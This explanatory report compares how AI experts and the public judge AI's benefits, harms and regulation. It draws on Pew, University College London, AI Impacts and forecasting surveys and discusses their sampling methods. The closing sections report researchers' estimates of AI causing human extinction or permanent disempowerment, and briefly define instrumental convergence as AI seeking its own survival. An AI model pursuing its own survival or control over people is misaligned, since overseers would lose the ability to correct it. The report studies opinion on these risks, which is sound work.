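# The gap between AI experts and the public on AI risks and regulation

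## How experts and the public are surveyed, and why their judgments of risk can differ

Polling organisations and academic researchers regularly ask both the public and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) what they expect from the technology. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2024, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults. Some 51% of the adults felt more concerned than excited about AI, and 15% of the experts did. Yet many researchers also take seriously the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of them in 2023 how likely this was, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the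 wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Experts and the public in Pew's surveys also shared a worry that regulation would fall short. These results partly reflect real differences of opinion, but they also depend on who answered and what the surveyors asked.

### Sampling the public and sampling experts

A good national poll uses a probability sample, in which nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, starts from a Postal Service list of addresses that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It picks households at random, writes to them, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. For its AI survey of August 2024, Pew selected 5,961 panel members, and 5,410 answered, a response rate of 91%. The rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts the people who ignored the original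 letter or later dropped out of the panel.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble the people who don't. If the two groups differ in ways that affect the results, the resulting error is called nonresponse bias. Pollsters reduce it by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches census figures for the population. Suppose that 60% of adults have no university degree, but only 40% of respondents lack one. Each answer from a non-graduate then counts one and a half times, and each answer from a graduate counts two-thirds. If 60% of non-graduates and 40% of graduates are worried about AI, weighting moves the overall result from 48% to 52%. The method works only for traits whose distribution in the population is known. If people who dislike technology refuse surveys whatever their age or education, weighting by those traits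 will not correct for their absence.

No census of AI experts exists, so nobody can weight a sample of them in this way. Researchers instead compile lists of people who have published or spoken about AI, and each team defines an expert differently. Pew defined an AI expert as someone living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. It emailed 7,933 such people and got 1,013 responses, about 13%. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% took part. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 preprint authors to take part in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London survey. Preprints are papers that researchers post online before formal review. The stated response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started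 the survey. About 5% finished it, and the final analysis used 4,260 responses, roughly 4% of those invited.

All three expert surveys had higher response rates than Pew's 3% for the public, but the public results represent their population more reliably because Pew knows that population's makeup. Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew Research Center, says in its *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence* that the expert results represent only the experts who responded. Pew gives those results a margin of error of plus or minus 3.1 percentage points, which accounts for chance variation but not nonresponse bias.

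A survey can substantially overstate concern about AI if worried researchers are more likely to respond. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 200 are deeply worried about AI. If 30% of the worried researchers and 12% of the others answer a survey, 60 of the 156 respondents will be deeply worried. The survey would report that 38% of researchers are deeply worried, when the true share is 20%. If both groups had been equally likely to respond, the same overall response rate would have produced no bias, so the response rate alone is not enough to tell whether a survey is biased.

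Surveyors can partly guard against non-response bias. AI Impacts paid respondents $50, and its 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. It also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also under-represented, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. These two distortions probably push the results in different directions, which is somewhat reassuring. However, surveyors can't look up non-respondents' opinions as they can their demographic details.

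### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers at least four groups with different knowledge and incentives. Academic researchers make up the bulk of most samples because they publish, which makes them the easiest to find. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Many academic researchers study narrow technical problems and have no special knowledge of labour markets or elections. Company staff may see systems before the public does, but their careers, and often their money, depend on the technology's success. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

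AI safety specialists study how advanced systems might cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They have thought longest about extinction, but many presumably chose the field because they were already worried about the danger, so any high estimate from them partly reflects who joins the field. They are probably a small minority in general surveys of researchers. As a rough upper bound on their share, AI Impacts uses the 10.3% of its respondents who said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

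Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments but may know little about machine learning. Their record is good evidence of skill with probabilities, but it is much harder to check whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

The choice of which group to survey therefore partly determines the result. The mix of experts also matters within a single study. Pew's list of conferences included NeurIPS, a major machine learning research meeting; FAccT, where researchers discuss fairness and accountability; and trade events such as the AI Summit New York. People at FAccT and people at trade events might well disagree about whether AI is going well. Kennedy also noted that male and female experts did not always agree. Because the responses are not weighted to correct the balance, whichever group replies in greater numbers shifts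 the overall result towards its own view.

### Four kinds of question

Surveys about AI also differ in what they ask for. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the question asks for | Example | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A feeling | Does the spread of AI make you more excited, more concerned, or both equally? | Share of people choosing each answer |
| A rating of concern about a named harm | How worried are you that criminals will use AI for fraud: not at all, somewhat, or very? | Share of people at each level |
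| A numerical probability | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that AI causes a disaster that kills a million people by 2050? | A spread of numbers, usually reduced to a median or mean |
| A policy preference | Should companies need a government licence to release powerful AI systems? | Share of people in favour |

The gap between experts and the public is measured here as the difference between the shares of each group that give the same answer. In Pew's surveys, 51% of the public and 15% of experts are more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 36 percentage points. AI Impacts' median of 5% can't be meaningfully subtracted from Pew's 51%, because Pew's figure is a share of people and AI Impacts' is the probability given by the median respondent.

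We also can't safely infer how worried people are, or what policies they support, from how likely they think a risk is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may be very worried because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose licensing because they expect the government to do it badly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of this from a survey of elected officials in counties, towns and cities. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but they differed more on policy. In 2023, 84% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans thought the government should regulate AI.

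The answer options a poll offers also affect its results. Hatz and colleagues observe that a substantial proportion of people say they are equally excited and concerned when polls offer that option. A poll with this middle option will show fewer "concerned" people than one that forces a choice, even if people feel the same way in both.

The way a question is asked can change the probabilities people give. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues first gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than under the usual prompt. AI Impacts knows of only one such result and doubts that it undermines its own figures, since a researcher who meant a minuscule chance would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.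 That seems a fair reply about its own respondents, but the experiment is still a good reason not to compare probabilities collected in different formats.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers to forecast extinction at all. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AI Impacts answers that policymakers act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and that rough estimates from many informed people are often better than the unspoken hunches of a few. The two positions are closer than they sound, because AI Impacts also warns that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. The forecasts do at least show that some people in the field are worried.

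The choice of average can also change a survey's headline result. Suppose five researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The median, or middle value, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 17.6%, because the one very worried researcher contributes most of the total. If that researcher switched from 70% to 20%, the mean would fall to 7.6% and the median would not move. The median better describes a typical respondent, while the mean is more sensitive to a worried minority. Comparing two surveys therefore requires knowing which average each one used.

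### Older explanations for the gap

Experts and the public can still disagree when a survey is well designed. Social scientists were studying such disagreements long before the current debate about AI. The classic account is the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which grew out of experiments on how people judge hazards. Slovic and colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a community service club, and professional risk experts to judge the risk of thirty activities and technologies. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

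The experts' judgments of risk closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year. Lay people's judgments depended more on whether the hazard was dreaded, unfamiliar, beyond the control of those exposed to it, or able to kill many people at once. Yet when the four groups rated the hazards on qualities like these, their ratings were quite similar. The experts also saw nuclear power as dreaded and uncontrollable, but they didn't count those qualities as part of its risk.

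AI has several of the same features. It is new, most people have little say in how companies build or use it, and some of the harms under discussion would be enormous. Slovic's research therefore offers a plausible explanation for why the public would be more concerned than experts, but much less reason to think that the experts are right. The experts in the nuclear case had estimates of annual deaths to work from, while AI researchers have nothing comparable for harms that haven't happened yet.

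Social research has found ignorance to be a flawed explanation of public mistrust, as O'Donovan and colleagues point out. Scholars use the term "deficit model" for the idea that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, and that education is the remedy. People do hold false beliefs about how AI works, and about 5% of the researchers in the University College London survey named poor public understanding among their chief worries. But the AI surveys fit the deficit model badly. If fear came mainly from ignorance, researchers should dismiss what the public fears. Instead, they picked the same three leading harms as the UK public did, and many of them assign a real probability to extinction. People can also worry too little about a danger because they haven't heard of it.

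Slovic's findings also suggest that experts and the public may be answering different questions. In a guide to risk communication, the National Academies called the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived and described lay people and experts as solving different problems. More technical knowledge would not remove a disagreement of this kind. For example, a researcher may be thinking about whether AI will do more good than harm overall, while a worker may be thinking about who will bear the harm and whether anyone asked them first.

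The deficit model also assumes that confidence in a technology grows steadily with knowledge of it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that this is too simple, drawing partly on his study of the engineers who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. People who produce the knowledge about a technology tend to be uncertain about it because they know how many judgment calls lie behind each test result. People one step removed, such as managers who are committed to the technology but rely on others' results, are the most confident. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders and supporters of rival technologies, so a graph of uncertainty against distance from the knowledge's producers has a trough in the middle.

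O'Donovan and colleagues believe that AI follows this pattern and that their survey supports it, but the evidence is suggestive at best. They found a wide range of opinions among researchers, but researchers who disagree with one another may each be quite sure of their own views. They also didn't ask the same questions of the investors and executives who ought to be in the trough. Pew's expert sample can't test the idea either, because it includes people from both positions, combining people who have published research papers with speakers at trade events.

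It may also be hard to say who is closest to the technology. Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed and observed climate modellers for a 2005 study, found that producers and users of knowledge were hard to tell apart, because scientists in many places contribute to a single model. Some users were also better than the modellers at spotting a model's shortcomings. The same is likely true of AI. University researchers who study a commercial chatbot produce knowledge about it, but they usually didn't help build it and may not know what data the company used to train it. The engineers who do know may be too attached to the system to see its faults.

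## Surveys that question both groups about benefits, harms and regulation

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The best evidence comes from Pew Research Center, which asked US adults and AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024. The two groups disagreed most about AI's benefits, and much less about several of its harms and about regulation.

### Benefits, harms and jobs

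In these selected Pew results, "good" means a very or somewhat positive impact over the next 20 years, and "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Good for the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Good for medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
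| Good for school education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Good for the news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Good for elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | 20 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Major harm to humans is extremely or very likely | 20% | 35% | 15 |

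The widest gaps concern work. Besides the 50-point gap on how people do their jobs, there is a 57-point gap on productivity, with 74% of experts and 17% of the public thinking it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive. The public was most hopeful about medical care, but experts were far more hopeful about it.

Only 17% of adults expected AI to be good for the country, but most of the rest did not expect it to be bad. While 35% expected a bad effect, 33% expected good and bad in equal measure, and 16% were unsure. Among experts, 15% expected a bad effect, so the two groups differ by 20 points on that answer, about half the gap between them on a good effect.

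Experts were at least as pessimistic as the public about AI's effects on politics and the media. Among experts, 61% expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public, and small majorities of both groups expected it to harm the news. The experts' optimism about medicine and work did not extend to areas that depend on people being able to trust what they read and see.

Pew found that 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, but the gap varied by occupation. In each group, 73% expected fewer cashiers and about 60% expected fewer journalists. The public was more pessimistic about teachers, doctors and musicians. Experts were more pessimistic about lawyers (38% expected fewer, against 23% of the public) and much more so about truck drivers (62% against 33%).

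The disagreement about truck drivers probably has more to do with beliefs about what AI can do than with optimism, since people who doubt that AI can drive have little reason to expect it to replace drivers. In the survey, 51% of experts thought AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public.

Experience may explain part of the wider gap too. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. But among people who had used one, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful, so getting more people to try chatbots might not close the gap. Experts may have more work that chatbots do well, such as programming. Experts were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them (76%, against 24% of the public).

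### Regulation

Pew asked both groups whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. The answers were close:

| More concerned that government will | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
| Go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure | 16% | 21% |

(Pew's running text swaps the two "not sure" figures. These come from its full list of results.)

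The shares of experts and the public who worried about too little regulation differed by only 2 points, but experts were more likely to worry about too much. Among the public, the share worried about too little regulation was 37 points larger than the share worried about too much, compared with 28 points among experts. Majorities of both groups were more worried about too little regulation, as were majorities of Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) in the public sample.

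This question is a limited guide to policy because it measures which mistake people fear more, not which rules they want. One person who fears weak regulation may want a licensing system for the most powerful models, while another may want only stronger privacy law. Pew also finished its surveys before the administration changed in January 2025, so respondents were judging a different government from the one that has since set US policy.

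Many of the people who fear too little regulation presumably also doubt that the government would regulate well, since 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. Similar shares, 59% of the public and 55% of experts, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Experts' confidence in companies differed widely depending on where they worked. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, almost the same share as the public, compared with 39% of experts at companies. Two-thirds of Pew's experts worked at universities and only about a fifth at companies, so the apparent agreement between experts and the public on this question is mostly agreement between academics and the public. A sample made up only of company experts would have shown a 20-point gap with the public. The difference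 over the government was smaller, with 56% of university experts and 48% of company experts lacking confidence in it.

### How the expert sample affects the 39-point gap

The gap between experts and the public is larger among men than among women. Among men, 63% of experts and 22% of the public expected AI to be good for the country, a gap of 41 points. Among women, 36% of experts and 12% of the public did, a gap of 24 points. Men made up 74% of the experts who answered and women 21%, so the overall expert result depends heavily on men's answers.

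If male and female experts are given equal weight, the share of experts with a positive view falls from 56% to 49.5%, and the gap falls from 39 points to about 32. So roughly a sixth of the gap has to do with gender rather than expertise, because the expert group is mostly male and the population is about half female. The reweighted figure isn't a more accurate measure of expert opinion, since men probably do outnumber women in the field.

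Other features of the sample seem to matter less. About 40% of the experts surveyed were students. Pew doesn't break down the answers by student status, but it does by age, and the youngest experts were about as positive as the oldest. Among those under 30, 57% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 54% of those aged 45 and over. Employer made a modest difference, as 55% of university experts and 63% of company experts gave a positive answer. The gap with the public would be 38 points if only university experts were counted and 46 points if only company experts were.

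Nonresponse is harder to assess. Pew puts the response rate among experts at 12%, slightly lower than the share of emailed experts who answered, because it also counts 444 people whose addresses it couldn't find. If 120 of 1,000 eligible experts respond and 56% of them give a positive answer, that makes 67 people. The views of the other 880 are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from about 7% (67 in 1,000), if none of them has a positive view, to about 95% (947 in 1,000), if all of them do.

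Neither extreme is at all likely, and the same exercise would make nearly any modern poll look worthless. It is more useful to calculate how different the non-respondents would have to be to change the conclusion. The gap would disappear if only 17% of all experts had a positive view, which would require a figure of about 12% among non-respondents. They would then be more negative than the general public, which is hard to believe of people who chose to work on AI. The gap would halve if about 34% of non-respondents had a positive view, which is far below the 56% among respondents, but not absurdly far.

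Pew's recruitment may have affected who answered. After an early trial brought in very few responses, Pew rewrote the invitation to be more appealing and to stress the topic's importance, and began offering a $25 gift card. Stressing the topic could attract people with strong opinions about AI, though not necessarily favourable ones. The evidence strongly suggests that experts are more positive than the public, but the 39-point gap is much less certain than Pew's margin of error implies.

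### Shared worries and different hopes

In the University College London survey, carried out in June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Eighty-seven percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth was reduced social interaction for researchers and worse customer service for the public.

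The figures for the public come from separate 2023 polls, here one by the UK's Office for National Statistics. The researchers worked in 92 countries, and only 11% of those who named a country were in the UK. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between the answers of UK-based researchers and the rest, which supports the comparison. Still, the two groups answered different surveys about a year apart, so small gaps between them mean little. A difference as large as 1% against 36% is unlikely to be due to differences in method.

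The survey also asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive.

The question measures only each researcher's main worry, so someone who named misinformation may still think that extinction is a serious possibility. Answers were so varied that even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Several answers related to existential risk also fell into separate categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, and less if some answers fell into more than one category.

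Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard looked more closely at how people combine hopes and fears, in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, whom they found through the contact authors of published papers, and compared them with a public survey. The response rate among scientists was 8%. They then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O’Donovan and colleagues report the shares as follows:

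| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to have a positive profile, but twice as many scientists had an ambivalent profile as a positive one. This suggests that many experts are hopeful about AI despite seeing large risks. Asking only whether AI will be good or bad overall would not reveal this.

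Experts may also give risks less weight when they form an overall opinion. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or AI regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and on how good or bad they were overall. The journal *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

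Experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. In their overall judgments, they also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. An expert and a lay person could therefore agree on an application's risks and benefits but still disagree about whether it was a good thing. This fits Slovic's findings on older technologies.

Brauner and colleagues also found that the two groups evaluated some topics similarly, including medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, and differed on others, including AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions. The overall pattern is more reliable than the results for any one scenario, because the 119 experts rated only 15 scenarios each, an average of about 25 expert ratings per scenario.

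### Newer studies of practitioners and company staff

One small survey found practitioners far more negative than Pew's experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals working on AI) and 212 members of the public in 2025. It found that 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public thought AI was having a negative impact on society. For the longer term, the figures were 51% and 77%.

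In Pew's surveys, only 15% of experts and 35% of the public expected a negative effect on the country. Opinion could have soured between 2024 and 2025, but the difference in results is probably due more to sampling. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey responses, and most respondents lived in Europe. People who dislike AI may have been especially keen to take part. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many people hold a negative view, but slightly better evidence that practitioners are less negative than the public, since the larger surveys also found this.

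Loakman and Lin also asked whether companies should be able to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. About 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. But 64% of practitioners were against, even though easier access to data would help many of them in their work. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample and similarly found that only about one in four researchers thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images.

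Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its own employees and the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, as did 5% of US workers. According to a Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the surveys took place in August 2026, covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, and used mostly the same questions for both groups.

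These employees aren't a sample of AI experts in general. They chose to work at a company that aims to build very powerful AI, and the survey can't separate any inside knowledge they have from wishful thinking or financial interest.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore find little sign that staff and the public have different ideas about how automation affects jobs. The two groups disagree about how much AI will be able to do and how much it already helps. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

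Anthropic's staff may differ from the experts in Pew's surveys, who were less worried than the public about job loss. If the staff expect much more automation than the public does and draw the same link between automation and unemployment, they should on average expect more unemployment too.

### Whether the gap has widened

It is unclear whether the gap has grown since 2024, because no one appears to have put Pew's questions to a comparable group of experts again. Pew has a longer record for the public. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in summer 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and was 51% in August 2024. If experts' views were stable over that period, the gap widened sharply between 2022 and 2023, but Pew has no expert figures from those years.

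More recent evidence points to continued public unease. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam for a podcast in September 2025, described a public that was "increasingly apprehensive" and a "night and day" gap between it and AI insiders. In the first wave of Anthropic's Public Record survey, conducted in November and December 2025, 64% of nearly 52,000 Americans feared that AI would cause job losses (Anthropic, 2026). *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 US adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, which put public sentiment about AI at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, on the negative side of the midpoint.

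None of these results can be compared with Pew's to measure a trend. For instance, Anthropic's 64% is higher than the 56% who told Pew they were extremely or very concerned about job loss, but the questions were different. And a rise in public worry would widen the gap only if experts had not become more worried too.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, almost certainly reused Pew's 2024 figures on AI and jobs. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap*, the Index reports that 73% of US "industry experts" expect AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, 50 points more than the public. Pew's figures were exactly the same. The label "industry experts" is also misleading, since most of Pew's experts worked at universities. The AI Index therefore doesn't independently confirm the gap or show that it was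 still the same size in 2026.

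## Researchers' estimates of catastrophe compared with public polls

The best-known numerical estimates of catastrophe come from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace has led surveys of conference authors since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report two of these surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 (17%) responded. The 2023 survey covered three more conferences and a journal, and drew 2,778 respondents.

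### What the AI Impacts surveys found

AI Impacts asked about extinction-level outcomes in four ways. Three of the questions asked what probability respondents put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These three differed in the cause or deadline they specified, and each respondent saw one of them, chosen at random.

Every respondent also saw the fourth question. It told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These are the 2023 results:

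| What the question asked about | Median | Gave at least 10% | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing the outcome | 5% | 47% | 1,321 |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 10% | 51% | 661 |
| Future AI advances causing it "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 41% | 655 |
| An "extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 38% | 2,704 |

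The second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause an extinction-level outcome, and it can't be more probable than all of them combined. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but naming a specific cause seems to have raised the estimates. The medians are therefore better read as "somewhere around 5% or 10%" than as precise measurements.

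Researchers' mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. The mean fell even though they had come to expect faster progress, with the date by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving moving from 2060 to 2047. They also put slightly less probability on extremely good outcomes, so opinion moved away from both extremes. The venues added in 2023 probably don't explain the change, since researchers from the original two conferences answered much as the full sample did that year.

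In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

About 70% of respondents also said society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, but 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". If both figures are accurate for the whole group, at least a quarter of researchers hold both views. The question about misunderstandings didn't specify which concerns about AI, so a respondent could dismiss popular fears of robot uprisings and still think the technical problem is serious.

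AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they don't appear to have been published as of December 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 paper, asked 241 AI models the first of the questions above and still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human researchers.

### Objections to the questions and the sample

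Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them adopted an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts.

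That fairly describes the fourth question, but the other three don't make this assumption and produced similar or higher numbers. Grace replied that researchers should be asked in at least one survey whether they consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of other topics. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

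Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts largely accepts this. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how extinction would happen. AI Impacts also concedes that some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying and how much to humanity permanently losing power. News reports of "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore go beyond what the survey found.

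A single median hides the diversity of researchers' opinions, as O'Donovan and colleagues complain. But Grace and colleagues also published the spread of answers, so the problem is mainly how other people quote the results. Their paper includes a chart of 800 individual responses, which range from near-certain optimism to near-certain pessimism.

Other critics questioned the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts left out conferences on AI ethics, and suggested that junior people were more likely to respond because they get less email. Seniority made little difference to the estimates. The missing ethics conferences are a real gap, and nobody can tell from the data whether people who publish at them would have given higher or lower numbers.

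AI Impacts has also received money from funders who want to reduce existential risk, so people could suspect it of seeking alarming answers. Grace says that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money is paid to respondents to reduce bias.

AI Impacts' best evidence against participation bias comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about extinction, yet their median was also 5%, so it is hard to attribute the headline figure to a committed minority. But the matching medians give little reason to trust the figure as a forecast, because these respondents had barely considered the question.

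### How the estimate depends on the expert

The lowest estimates come from superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through several stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accuracy. The highest estimates come from 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields, who answered a survey before a summit in February 2026.

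The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, and told respondents to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

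| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
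| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

Some of the variation in estimates comes from asking about different outcomes. The 2022 tournament also asked about an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the medians were higher than for extinction, at 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. On both questions, the experts' median was roughly six to eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' 3% for extinction has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 10%, so it doesn't clearly differ from AI Impacts' 5%.

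The safety leaders' 25% is even harder to interpret. Their question covered every cause of disaster, including nuclear war and pandemics, and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%. The organisers also chose whom to invite, though answers still ranged from 5% to 95%.

A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned experts gave a median of 20% and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, 0.12%. Because of how the institute chose participants, the size of that gap is not evidence of how common either view is. The 2026 panel is more informative about why people disagree, because its experts gave a figure five times higher if they assumed rapid progress. Two people could therefore give very different estimates of catastrophe mostly because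 they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

Estimates of nearer-term risks depend just as much on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But its examples of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which are far less severe than extinction.

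*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed what experts knew about the arguments that AI is dangerous. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

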